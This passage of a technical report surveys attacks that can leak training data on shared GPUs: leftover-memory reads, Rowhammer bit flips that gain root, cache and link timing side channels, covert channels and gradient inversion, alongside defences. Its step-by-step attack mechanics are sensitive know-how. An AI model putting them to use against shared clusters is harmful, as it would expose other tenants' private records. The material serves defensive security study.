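Newer NVIDIA software does overwrite this memory with zeros after a program releases it, at least in the setup that Lin, Yan and colleagues tested. They exploited this by filling the free memory with a known pattern, letting the victim's program run, and looking for pages that had turned to zeros. They found about 100 such pages, which they used to identify where the victim's secret would probably be the next time the program ran.

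Each of a GPU's processing units also has a smaller scratch memory, called local memory, which holds the data the unit is working on and needs clearing between programs. In 2024 Sorensen and Khlaaf showed in *LeftoverLocals* that many GPUs didn't clear it (CVE-2023-4969). Their test used a "writer" program that filled local memory with known values and a "listener" program that repeatedly read local memory it had never written to, so the GPU was leaking data if the listener found the writer's values.

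GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination let one program read data that another had left in local memory, but the NVIDIA cards that Sorensen and Khlaaf tested did not. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the attacker's program could read about 5.5 MB at a time, all of the card's local memory. This added up to about 181 MB over a single chatbot answer from a model with seven billion parameters, enough for Sorensen and Khlaaf to reconstruct the answer. Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes, and Apple fixed its newest chips but not all of its older ones. AMD planned a mode that clears the memory between programs, but administrators would have to switch it on, so an operator who shares AMD cards between users should check that setting.

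LeftoverLocals is less suited to stealing a training batch. The 1,024 pictures take up

$$1{,}024 \times 224 \times 224 \times 3 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 617 \text{ MB},$$

if each is 224 by 224 pixels and each of its three colour values takes four bytes. Local memory on the AMD card could hold less than one percent of that at any moment, mixed with pieces of parameters and activations. A patient listener might collect recognisable fragments of images. Text is harder to judge. The chatbot attack worked because the attackers knew the model and caught the values from which it chose each word. When a company fine-tunes a public model, the same approach might reveal the model's guesses at the next word, which often match the training text but aren't a copy of it.

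In 2024 Pustelnik, Saß and Seifert found registers leaking again on some GPUs from Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, which started a program without clearing the registers that the previous one had used. They recovered pixels, intermediate values from image-recognition models and the output of a language model. Registers hold even smaller and more scattered pieces of data than local memory, so rebuilding a training record from them would take considerable work.

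### Rowhammer on graphics memory

The memory chips can also fail to keep jobs apart. They store each bit as a tiny electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Each time the chip opens a row to read it, neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The chip refreshes every row many times a second, but a program that opens one row often enough between refreshes can flip a bit in a nearby row. An attacker using this effect, called Rowhammer, needs access only to a row close to the one that changes.

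Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for about a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar produced it on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6. GPU memory takes about four times as long to respond as ordinary memory, which makes hammering slower. They compensated by running many threads in parallel and reached close to 500,000 row openings per refresh period. The least stable bit they found needed about 12,300 openings of one row to flip. The chips' defence tracks heavily used rows and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. It could track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of a memory chip), so the researchers defeated it by spreading the accesses over 17 or more.

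The attack flipped eight bits across four memory banks. Lin and colleagues used these flips to damage image-recognition models, and a single flip in the right place cut one model's accuracy from 80 percent to almost zero. The attack changed data but didn't read any. They noticed that the values of nearby bits affect how often a bit flips, and suggested that an attacker could use this to infer a neighbouring job's data without corrupting the page tables, but they left that attack to future work.

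In spring 2026, three research groups showed how to turn a flipped bit into reading access. They aimed at the page tables. Suppose a flip changes bit $b$ in the part of an entry that stores a location. On the A6000, that part starts at bit 8 and counts in blocks of 4 KiB, or $2^{12}$ bytes, so the flip moves the location by

$$2^{\,b-8}\times 2^{12} = 2^{\,b+4}\ \text{bytes}.$$

A flip in bit 20 of the attacker's page-table entry moves the address it points to by 16 MiB, and a flip in bit 31 moves it by 32 GiB. The entry then points to a location the driver did not set. By controlling when memory fills up and when it becomes free, the attacker can get another of their own page tables placed at that location. Their program can then edit that page table, and so read or change anything on the card.

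In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found 34 unstable bits in six banks of an A6000, nine of them in usable positions. Finding each usable bit took about three hours, and taking control of the card's memory then took 17 seconds on average.

They tested this access on encryption keys that stayed in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, and captured the full key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They also read a language model's parameters while it was answering queries. They didn't attack a training job, but a batch is an easier target than those keys because it stays in memory for a whole training step. They read 2 MB in 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds. At that speed, reading the 617 MB batch of pictures would take less than a tenth of a second, which fits into a single 250-millisecond turn while the victim's job is paused. Copying data off the card is slower. They took around a minute and a half to copy a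 model of about 16 GB, and at that rate the batch would take about 3.5 seconds. The attacker would still have to find the batch among tens of gigabytes of parameters and activations.

*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, tested 25 cards and found bit flips in nearly all the A6000s among them. Hammering the rows on both sides of a target produced an average of 129 flips per bank, compared with two in the 2025 work. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, found more than 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card. The researchers corrupted the table one level above the page tables, which let them substitute their own page table.

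### From the card to the host

An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can set the two bits that indicate "host memory" and try to read the machine's main memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge both did this and gained read and write access to all host memory. That includes the page cache and the memory of every data-loading worker, so an attacker could copy training records without becoming root. The attacker could also easily become root by editing the kernel's record of their identity.

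The IOMMU blocks this step by limiting the GPU to the parts of host memory that the driver has assigned to it. Both attacks work only when it is off. It is off by default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), so many machines run without it. Switching it on is therefore an easy and effective improvement.

GPUBreach gets past the IOMMU by using the buffers in host memory through which the GPU and its driver exchange messages, which the IOMMU has to leave open. Lin, Yan and colleagues found that the driver used a length from one of these messages without checking it, so a false value made the driver write past the end of a buffer and over its own control data. They used this to change chosen locations in the kernel's memory and gain root. The attack has some preconditions, including that the attacker first learns certain kernel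 addresses through a separate side channel. The Hacker News (2026) covered it alongside the other two attacks, which appeared at about the same time.

The weakness in the driver is a software bug that doesn't depend on the type of memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues confirmed this part of the attack on a laptop RTX 3080 and a server L4 by simulating the bit flips, since neither card produced real ones. Any other method of taking over a GPU's page tables could lead to the same result. The researchers found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them, and NVIDIA could block this part of the attack by adding the checks, without new hardware.

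Google paid a $600 reward for GPUBreach, compared with $250,000 for the Januscape escape from a virtual machine. The reward was probably smaller because a cloud provider can attach a whole GPU to one customer's virtual machine. The driver then runs inside that virtual machine, so the attack gives the customer root access to a system they already control. The IOMMU, which the hypervisor manages, still prevents the GPU from accessing memory outside that virtual machine. GPUBreach is far more serious where containers from different users share one kernel and one GPU.

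### What error correction stops

To defend against Rowhammer, NVIDIA mainly recommends switching on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores check bits with the data. The A6000 appears to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. The code repairs a single flipped bit. It detects two flips in the same 16 bytes but can't repair them. Three flips can produce the same check result as a single flip of a different bit, in which case the hardware flips that correct bit, records a successful repair and lets the program continue with four wrong bits.

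The attacks from the spring all assumed that ECC was off, and they produced so few bit flips that ECC would have stopped them. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) changed this in September by producing far more flips. Earlier attacks spent much of their time opening decoy rows to divert the chip's own defence from the target. GPUThor opens the rows next to its target far more often than the decoys, and times this around the moments when the defence acts. It produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for the original GPUHammer, and 377,000 on an A5000.

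With so many flips, some land close together. Lin, Qu and colleagues hammered four banks on an A6000 with ECC on and got 94 double errors and one triple error. A double error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The researchers could cause about one double error an hour, which would ruin a training run's schedule but wouldn't by itself reveal any data.

For about 10 milliseconds after the card detects a double error, programs keep running and can use the corrupted page table. On a machine with the IOMMU off, the attacker needed less than one millisecond to change the host's memory and become root. The triple error had no such time limit and gave root even with the IOMMU on. The search for suitable bits took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. With ECC off, the entire process took 1.1 minutes on the same card.

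| Attack | Card used | Error correction | IOMMU | Result on the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | All host memory readable and writable |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 | Off | Off | All host memory readable and writable, then root |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Root |
| GPUThor, double error | RTX A6000 | On | Off | Root |
| GPUThor, triple error | RTX A6000 | On | On | Root |

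ECC is still worth its overhead on a shared card that handles private records. It forces an attacker to spend days on a card instead of a minute, and failed attempts leave traces. It takes up about 6 percent of the card's memory and slowed the machine-learning programs in the GPUHammer tests by 3 to 10 percent. But Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, and the provider that Lin, Qu and colleagues used for three of their cards gave them no way to turn it on.

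### Does this reach the memory used in large training runs?

All of these flips happened on workstation and desktop cards with GDDR6 memory, whereas large training runs use HBM. None of these studies broke the isolation between jobs on an HBM card. GPUHammer caused no flips on an A100, and GPUThor caused none on an A30. GPUThor also failed on every newer-generation card it was tested on, including the L4 and L40, so GDDR memory alone doesn't make a card vulnerable to the known attacks.

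HBM chips can suffer from Rowhammer. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun and Osseiran (2023) flipped bits in six HBM2 chips, following a shorter study from the same year, *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips*. They mounted the chips on programmable test boards that send commands directly to the memory. This is much easier than attacking from a rented GPU, where the attacker has to work through the GPU's caches and memory controller. One chip also contained an undocumented defence that counts how often each row opens. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite tests in which HBM2 needed around 20,000 openings of a row before a bit flipped, compared with 12,300 on their A6000.

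The researchers offer three possible reasons why the A100 showed no flips. Its memory may tolerate more hammering, its built-in defence may be better, or error correction inside the chips may have hidden single flips. A stronger attack would have much chance of working only in the last case, because several flips close together can defeat that correction too. NVIDIA's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell, the generations that include its H100 and B200 training cards, among those that Rowhammer may affect.

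Rowhammer is therefore a plausible future threat to large clusters with HBM, but their operators have more urgent problems in their kernels and container tools. However, the negative results come from only two card models and from access patterns developed for GDDR6. In about 14 months, the known attacks on GDDR6 went from eight bit flips on one card to root access despite ECC. A hospital or university department that trains on shared A6000s should treat the threat as current.

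### Protecting a shared card

The most dependable protection is to give each customer a whole GPU, attached to their own virtual machine. This keeps other jobs' data off the card, and the IOMMU blocks the card from accessing other customers' memory. The provider also has to clear the card's memory before the next customer gets it.

MIG is the next best choice on cards that have it. Each partition uses separate memory channels, so a customer can't hammer the rows next to another customer's data. But an attacker might still corrupt the page tables of their own partition, and Lin, Yan and colleagues list GPUBreach's effect under MIG as unknown. Time-slicing and the Multi-Process Service put different users' data in the same memory banks, so they are suitable only for users who trust one another.

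NVIDIA could make the known attacks much harder by having the driver keep page tables in a separate region, away from any memory that users can hammer. Bit flips in a user's own rows would then no longer reach the page tables. GPUBreach needs unified memory, which moves data automatically between the card and the host, to place its page tables. Administrators can already disable unified memory, but some programs depend on it.

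Operators with ECC can also watch for hammering, since a healthy card rarely corrects many errors. A sudden rise in corrected errors or retired memory rows is good reason to stop a job and investigate. An alarm should be based on how fast the error count rises, because Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops. A triple error, the most dangerous case, doesn't make the card retire a row, so the only trace of it may be a single "corrected" error in the record.

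## What a neighbour can learn from timing and contention

Jobs that share hardware slow each other down, even when every barrier between them works as designed. Two programs sometimes have to wait for each other when they use the same cache, link between GPUs or memory controller (the circuit that handles all traffic to a group of memory chips). An attacker who times their own reads can work out when the neighbouring job was busy. Most of these attacks need only an ordinary account.

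The delays an attacker measures reveal something about the training data only if the records change how the job uses the shared hardware, and in much of training they barely do. An image model that receives every picture at the same size does the same arithmetic in the same order, whatever the picture shows. That order depends on the model's design, which is why most attacks of this kind have recovered a model's architecture or identified the workload.

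### Prime-and-probe on a GPU cache

Prime-and-probe gives the most detailed signal. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues used it between two GPUs of an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server with eight P100 cards. Each card has a 4 MB cache that all its processing units share. The cache is divided into 2,048 sets, each with room for 16 blocks of 128 bytes. A block's address determines which set it goes into. When a full set receives a new block, it drops the least recently used one.

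A P100 caches data from its own memory even when the request comes from another card. An attacker on a second card can therefore reserve memory on the victim's card over NVLink, and their data then competes with the victim's for space in the cache. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker looks for 16 of their own blocks that belong to the same set. They read one block, then a growing number of others, then the first one again. Once the first block becomes slow to read, the block they added last must have pushed it out, so the two share a set.
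2. They read all 16 blocks, which fills the set with their data. This is the "prime" step.
3. They wait briefly while the victim's program runs.
4. They read the 16 blocks again and time each read, which is the "probe". A read of about 630 clock cycles means the block is still in the cache. About 950 cycles means that another program has used the set and pushed the block out.
5. They repeat this for many sets and get a map of which parts of the cache the victim used at each moment.

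The map contains no values from the victim's memory. It doesn't even give exact addresses, because on a P100 each set serves

$$\frac{2^{34}\ \text{bytes of memory}}{2^{7}\ \text{bytes per block}\times 2^{11}\ \text{sets}} = 2^{16} = 65{,}536\ \text{blocks},$$

so a slow probe narrows the victim's access down to one of about 65,000 places. That can still be enough to break encryption software that looks up table entries at positions determined by the key. A network that reads all its parameters in a fixed order gives away much less.

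### The first attacks on models in training

The earliest of these attacks relied on performance counters, which record hardware events such as cache misses to help programmers speed up their code. In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues ran a spy program with ordinary user rights on the same NVIDIA GPU as the victim, a small benchmark program that trains a network by back-propagation. The spy kept the GPU's caches and arithmetic units busy and recorded its own counters, which changed whenever the victim competed for the same parts. A classifier used these readings to infer the size of the network's input layer, which ranged from 64 to 65,536 neurons, and was right 88.6 percent of the time.

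NVIDIA responded by letting administrators reserve the counters for privileged users. Leaky DNN, a 2020 attack by Wei and colleagues, got around this restriction. According to *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, the attacker shared a GPU with a victim in another virtual machine and installed an older driver, without the restriction, in their own virtual machine. The attacker then used the counters to infer design settings of a simple multi-layer network and the image-recognition models ZFNet and VGG16 while they were training. These settings included layer dimensions, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. A driver restriction is therefore weak protection when customers can choose their own driver version.

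Dutta and colleagues needed neither counters nor special rights. Their victim was a network with one hidden layer, training on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. They watched 1,024 cache sets and counted the average number of misses:

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Average cache misses |
|---|---|
| 64 | 5,653 |
| 128 | 6,846 |
| 256 | 8,744 |
| 512 | 10,197 |

In a run with two epochs (full passes through the dataset), they could also see both passes on the map with the naked eye. They demonstrated the principle on a quiet machine, tried only four sizes, and gave no success rate for guessing the size of an unknown network. The number of misses less than doubled while the layer grew eightfold.

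All three attacks recovered facts about the model or the job, but none recovered a training record. The hardware is now old. Cluster operators can prevent the cache attack by not letting one user reserve memory on another user's GPU. Later cards can also divide the cache with MIG, although the P100 and its successor, the V100, can't. Researchers have since turned to components that remain shared under these defences.

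Naghibijouybari and colleagues also tested how well coarser measurements defend against such attacks. They used a different leak, an interface that reports free GPU memory, and tried to recognise which of 50 websites a browser was showing. With only a strict limit on how often a program could query the interface, the attacker was still right 40 percent of the time. Rounding the reported memory to 8 MB cut this to about 7 percent, and rounding to 4 MB combined with a query limit cut it to about 4 percent. They expected the same approach to work for performance counters but didn't test it.

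### Links between GPUs

A job that trains on several GPUs sends large amounts of data between them. In *NVBleed* (2025), Zhang, Marquez and colleagues timed small packets that a spy program sent over an NVLink connection the victim was also using. Even four bytes of traffic from another program could delay a packet by more than 10 percent. The 18 victim programs were ten neural networks training on MNIST and eight molecular simulations. The researchers tested a DGX-1 with P100 cards and a rented Google server with V100 cards. The table gives F1 scores for identifying the program, which combine the share of the attacker's guesses that are right with the share of cases they catch. A perfect score is 100 percent.

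| GPUs used by the victim | Machine | Timing alone | Timing and performance counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | P100 | 83% | 92% |
| 2 | V100 | 97% | 98% |
| 8 | P100 | 82% | 91% |
| 8 | V100 | 73% | 85% |

Blocking the counters makes the attack 1 to 12 percentage points less accurate, as the difference between the last two columns shows. This is worthwhile but far from enough to stop the attack. The scores come from a small test, with about ten recordings per program and a fixed list of candidates that the attacker had studied beforehand.

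Blocking the counters matters more between virtual machines. On Google's cloud, the attacker's virtual machine couldn't compete with the victim's for the link, so timing revealed nothing about the victim. But once the attacker installed an older driver in their own virtual machine, the counters still included the victim's traffic. Zhang and colleagues used the counters to identify which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was rendering, with F1 scores above 88 percent.

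The rendering attack revealed what the victim was working on because different characters caused different traffic. Training traffic usually doesn't vary with the content of the data in this way. When each GPU holds a copy of the model, the GPUs mainly exchange gradients, and the size of a gradient depends on the number of parameters, not on what the records contain.

### Jobs that take turns on one GPU

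Kim and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) found a signal in how a GPU switches between jobs. On three generations of desktop cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090, the default driver settings gave each program at most about 2 milliseconds at a time, much less than the 250 milliseconds that common scheduling tools set.

Their spy program runs an empty loop that needs 2.5 milliseconds. Because this exceeds the limit, the GPU has to interrupt the loop once and let the victim run. If the victim takes 0.5 milliseconds and the switch and measurement add 0.2, the loop finishes after

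$$2.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.2\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

The attacker subtracts the known parts to get the length of the victim's turn, and repeats the loop to get the pattern of the victim's work over time. The loop uses hardly any memory or cache, so tools that look for suspicious cache activity are unlikely to detect it.

The victim trained one of 20 well-known image models on 4,000 ImageNet pictures. The attacker, an ordinary user, identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.4 percent. The score was 94.8 percent when the victim used the same pictures the attacker had practised on and 94.0 percent when the pictures were different, so the attacker's measurements reflected the model much more than the pictures. However, the researchers didn't try to tell one set of pictures from another. Other programs on the GPU made the attack harder. When the number of these programs differed between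 practice and attack, the average score fell to 68 percent and the lowest to 50 percent, which is still ten times better than guessing.

Kim and colleagues suggest less precise timers for ordinary users, or turns of equal length for everyone, but they measured neither. They also recommend MIG, since jobs in separate partitions don't take turns with each other.

### What MIG leaves shared

MIG does stop prime-and-probe. In *Behind Bars*, also from USENIX Security 2026, Gu, Levine and colleagues repeated the test 1,000 times for each kind of activity on an H100. Ordinary reads and writes in one partition never pushed another partition's data out of the cache. Only a program shutting down did, because that empties the whole card's cache, and it happens too rarely to be of much use to an attacker.

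They found a weaker signal that MIG doesn't block. A program gives the GPU its work as a long series of short routines (also called kernels, but unrelated to the operating system's kernel). On an H100, starting a routine triggers memory barriers, which make the GPU finish earlier memory operations before it begins later ones. Because these barriers affect every partition, they slowed a certain type of read in the attacker's partition by about 0.7 percent. The delay was steady, and the attacker could use it to tell how often the neighbour was starting new routines.

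Gu and colleagues tried this on models that were answering questions. They identified which of 20 language models was running, with an F1 score of 94 percent. For one model, they also determined the exact length of an answer with 97.4 percent accuracy, as long as the model handled one request at a time. Training also starts many routines, so the method may well identify a model in training, but they didn't test that.

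The attack worked equally well on an H200. It failed on the older A100 and A30 because starting a routine on those cards doesn't trigger these barriers. NVIDIA told the researchers that its Blackwell cards isolate partitions more strongly, which weakens the signal. Customers can also defend themselves by combining many short routines into fewer long ones, or by renting a second partition and using it to create random barriers as noise. The effects of these two defences have not been measured, and combining routines can take a lot of programming.

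Earlier attacks on MIG used other shared parts. On the A100 generation, partitions shared a cache for address translations, which let an attacker identify an image model while it was loading. NVIDIA says the H100 generation fixes this. All partitions still share the card's PCIe connection to the host. Gu and colleagues note that contention on this connection is hard to exploit against a finished model that fits in GPU memory, but that training moves much more data across it. For a training job, PCIe contention may be the more useful of the two signals, though traffic from other devices makes it noisy.

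### Separate GPUs that share host memory

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes the shared cache and the shared schedule, but all the GPUs in a server still use its main memory. In November 2026, Song, Cao and colleagues showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that sharing this memory is enough to leak information. The attacker reserves pinned memory, has their own GPU read it repeatedly, and times the reads. When a victim on another GPU writes to host memory through the same memory controller, the attacker's reads slow down. The attack needs no NVLink, root access or performance counters, and it worked across processes, containers and user accounts.

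The delay depended mostly on how many different pages of memory the victim wrote to. At a constant 4 GB per second, a victim that kept reusing a small region had almost no effect, while one that spread its writes over a large region added 80 nanoseconds to each read. The effect levelled off once the region exceeded about 24 MiB. The IOMMU is probably the cause. It has to look up every page in tables in host memory and caches only recent results, so writing to more pages causes more lookups. The signal disappeared when Song and colleagues switched the IOMMU off and returned when they switched it back on. Operators should still leave it on, because it also limits which host memory a compromised GPU can reach.

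Song and colleagues tested the channel on language models that were answering questions with part of their data in host memory. The attacker could rank answers by length almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99), but only when they could tell where one answer ended and the next began. With the three larger models, that worked in six of nine runs. The attacker could sometimes also tell that a model had refused a request, because some models' refusals are short. A widely used production system, vLLM with LMCache, leaked nothing measurable in four configurations, probably because it writes to host memory in short bursts. In a synthetic test, the signal appeared only when the average transfer rate was above about 2 GB per second.

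Only writes from the GPU to host memory produced the strong signal. Transfers in the other direction changed the attacker's read time by 3 nanoseconds or less, so an attacker would hardly be able to detect training batches through this channel, since they travel from the host to the GPU. Checkpoints travel from the GPU to the host, and Song and colleagues name large checkpoint writes as a likely target, though they didn't test any. A neighbour who timed one might learn when the job saves and roughly how big the model is.

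Of the defences tested, placing customers on separate memory controllers worked best. On a server with two processors, a victim on the attacker's controller added 336 nanoseconds to each read, while a victim on the other controller added 0.3 nanoseconds. This defence requires no change to the training code, but it limits how many customers can share a machine, and nobody has yet measured how much it reduces speed.

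The other tested defence is footprint flattening, in which a program pads its memory use so that it always touches the same number of pages. The attacker tried to tell two workloads apart and retrained their classifier to account for the defence. Their accuracy fell from 96 percent without padding to 70 percent with 64 MiB of padding and 47 percent with 256 MiB, which is no better than chance. The padding uses memory bandwidth, and Song and colleagues don't claim that the overhead is small.

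### How much data could get out this way

An attacker who has code running inside the victim's job can get much more out of these channels. Suppose a tampered software package in a hospital's training job can read the records, but a firewall keeps it from sending them anywhere. The package could still signal a 1 by writing to many pages of host memory and a 0 by pausing, while the attacker's job on another GPU times its own reads to detect the signal.

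Song and colleagues sent 20 bits per second this way, with an error rate of 0 to 2 percent. At that speed, a gigabyte would take

$$\frac{8\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}}{20\ \text{bits per second}} = 4\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 12.7\ \text{years}.$$

A 256-bit encryption key would take 13 seconds. The other covert channels are faster:

| Shared part | Best reported rate | 256-bit key | 11 MiB of question-and-answer pairs | 1 GB |
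|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory (Song and colleagues) | 20 bits/s, reliably | 13 seconds | 53 days | 12.7 years |
| Barriers across MIG partitions (Gu and colleagues) | 1.57 kilobits/s | 0.2 seconds | 16 hours | 59 days |
| NVLink (Zhang and colleagues) | 70.59 kilobits/s | Under 0.01 seconds | 22 minutes | 31 hours |
| Cache of another GPU (Dutta and colleagues) | 3.95 megabytes/s | Under 0.01 seconds | 3 seconds | 4 minutes |

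These times leave out the extra data needed to correct errors. The host-memory channel can go faster, but at 100 bits per second about 9 percent of the bits arrived wrong. Other jobs also slow the channels down. Two busy neighbours roughly halved the MIG channel's capacity.

On a DGX-1 that lets users reserve memory on each other's cards, the cache channel is fast enough to copy out an entire dataset. On the newer hardware in the table, an attacker could realistically copy out only a key or a storage password. In every case, the accomplice program that sends the data must already be able to read it, so checking software packages before they run protects against all four channels.

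Without an accomplice, the attacker gets far less: only what the victim's normal behaviour happens to give away.

### When the records could affect the timing

Several experiments, all on models that were already trained, have recovered facts about a model's input. *Stealthy Inference Attack on DNN via Cache-based Side-Channel Attacks* reports that, on MobileNet v1, the most vulnerable image model it tested, the attack distinguished one sensitive label from all the others with 99 percent success and identified the exact label 75.6 percent of the time. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack on networks that save time by skipping multiplications by zero. The number skipped depends on the input, so the running time helped predict how the network had classified it. Chips that switch off idle parts to save power can also make timing depend on the data, which is relevant to membership inference.

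Training differs from these cases mainly because it handles records in batches. If 1,024 records go through the GPU together, the attacker gets one combined signal for all of them. A fine-tuning job with a batch of one or two long documents is more exposed. Each record also normally appears once per epoch, in a different batch each time, so an attacker who knew the shuffling order might separate the contributions of individual records. No published experiment appears to have tried this.

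Three common kinds of training do let the records affect the workload.

**Text of varying length.** Longer documents take more time to process, so if a program pads each batch only to the length of its longest document, the time per step depends on that length. The answer-length attacks by Gu and Song show that timing can reveal lengths precisely enough to be useful, at least for one request at a time. In a set of medical notes, an unusually long file may belong to an unusually ill patient. Nobody seems to have measured this leak in a training job. Developers of large language models often avoid it unintentionally, because they join documents and cut the text into pieces of equal length. Some programs then skip the arithmetic between unrelated documents to save time, which makes the timing depend on length again.

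**Sparse lookups.** A recommendation model keeps a table with one row for each product or user, and each training record uses only a few of the rows. The memory accesses therefore depend directly on what a person bought or watched. Prime-and-probe could in principle narrow down which rows the model read. The host-memory channel would at most give the number of different pages, and even that only roughly: when Song and colleagues tried to sort footprints into five sizes, they were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. If the table is in host memory and the GPU writes changed rows back to it, the traffic does go in the direction that leaks. None of the experiments on GPU contention used such a model as the victim. (A hostile operating system can observe page accesses far more directly than a neighbour can.)

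**Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each word fragment to one or a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the choice depends on the text. Gu and colleagues ran a small mixture-of-experts model on 20 prompts with the same number of word fragments. From another MIG partition, they could identify which prompt it was processing with an F1 score of 99 percent. This is the strongest evidence so far that a neighbour can learn about the content of text from contention alone, but the attacker only had to choose among 20 prompts they had already recorded. Training should blur the signal, because a batch mixes many texts and developers usually push the model to spread its work evenly over the experts. However, large models often keep their experts on different GPUs, so the routing also affects how much data crosses each link. No one seems to have tried an NVLink attack like NVBleed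 on such a training job yet, though the experiment would be valuable.

Developers can reduce all three leaks by making every step do the same amount of work. They can use pieces of text of equal length, and fix the number of lookups per record and the number of word fragments per expert. Equal-length text adds almost no computing time if the program joins documents instead of adding blanks, but the other two measures waste some. A fixed number of lookups hides only how many rows a record uses, and the attacker may still find out which ones. For data that justifies the extra computing time, renting the whole server is usually simpler.

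## Inferring training records from gradients and timing

Gradients reveal far more about training records than contention between jobs does. The training program computes each gradient directly from the records, and in some networks an attacker who has a gradient can recover a record from it by simple division. Researchers call this gradient inversion.

Research on inferring training records from gradients mostly concerns federated learning, where several organisations train one model together. Hospitals, for example, keep their patients' scans and send only gradients to a central server, which averages them and updates the shared model. Studies usually assume that the attacker is the server's operator, who follows the training protocol but tries to work out from the gradients what the scans show. The GPUs in an ordinary cluster exchange the same kind of gradients, so the attacks matter there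 too.

### Recovering a record by division

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the whole input $x$. Neuron $i$ multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and then adds one more parameter, the bias, so that $z_i = w_i\cdot x + b_i$. Let $\delta_i$ be the neuron's error, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with $z_i$. Raising a weight changes $z_i$ in proportion to the input value it multiplies, while raising the bias changes $z_i$ by exactly the same amount. The chain rule therefore gives

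$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i}=\delta_i\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i}=\delta_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{\partial \ell/\partial w_i}{\partial \ell/\partial b_i}.$$

Suppose the input is $(2,-1,3)$ and the error is 0.5. The weight gradient is $(1,-0.5,1.5)$ and the bias gradient is 0.5. An attacker who has only these four numbers can divide the first three by the fourth to recover the exact input, $(2,-1,3)$.

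*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that an attacker can recover the input to a fully connected layer anywhere in a network if at least one of the layer's neurons has a non-zero error. The attacker divides that neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient. If all the earlier layers are also fully connected, the attacker can work back to the record itself. Image models usually start with other kinds of layers, so the division gives only the features that the last layer received, not the picture.

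The last layer also gives away the label. With the usual loss function, the error of each output neuron is the model's predicted probability for that class, minus one if the class is correct. Only the correct class has a negative error, and *iDLG* (2020) identifies it by comparing the directions of the gradients. (If most of a gradient is zero, the positions of the other entries can reveal labels too.)

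A second record in the batch spoils the division. Let it be $(0,4,1)$ with an error of 0.25. The program averages the two gradients, and the attacker's ratio becomes

$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[0.5\,(2,-1,3)+0.25\,(0,4,1)\big]}{\tfrac12\,(0.5+0.25)}=\frac{(0.5,\;0.25,\;0.875)}{0.375}\approx(1.33,\;0.67,\;2.33).$$

This is two-thirds of the first record plus one-third of the second, and it matches neither. If the errors had been 0.5 and −0.5, the bias gradient would have been zero and the attacker couldn't have divided by it. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) derives the same kind of mixture for batches of any size. But many networks use neurons that switch off for some inputs. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, that neuron's ratio still gives the record exactly.

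*Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks* (2023) proposes removing the biases, which hardly affected accuracy in its tests. This protects the record less than it seems to, because even without the bias gradient the attacker still has $(1,-0.5,1.5)$, which is the record multiplied by an unknown number. If the record is a picture, the attacker's copy differs from it mostly in brightness and contrast.

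### Reconstruction by trial and error

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, found a more general method, which also works on networks where division fails. The attacker starts with a random input $x'$ and a random label $y'$, runs them through the model and compares the resulting gradient with the stolen gradient $g$. They then adjust the input and label, and leave the model alone, to make the difference as small as possible:

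$$\min_{x',\,y'}\ \big\lVert \nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(y',f_\theta(x')\big)-g\big\rVert^2 .$$

As the gradients become more alike, the random input turns into something close to the real record. Zhu and colleagues recovered almost exact pictures of digits and faces this way. From BERT, an early language model, they recovered mostly readable sentences after 30 rounds of adjustment. The conditions for the image attacks were favourable, however, because the networks had random, untrained parameters, the researchers had replaced some of the networks' components with smoother ones, and the largest batch contained eight pictures.

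Geiping and colleagues made the method work on standard, trained image models, including one with 152 layers. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, because a gradient's length mainly reflects how well the model already handles the record. The results varied widely between pictures: a photo of two fish was easy to recognise from its reconstruction, while the reconstruction of a black swan revealed almost nothing. They also recovered several recognisable pictures from the average gradient of 100. Averaging therefore protected most of the records in that batch but not all, which is not enough protection for records such as medical scans.

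### Why text survives averaging better

A language model represents each word fragment (token) as a vector from a fixed list, so an attacker trying to recover text can test every entry on the list. Pictures lack this weakness, though text seems harder to recover because an attacker can't gradually adjust one word into another.

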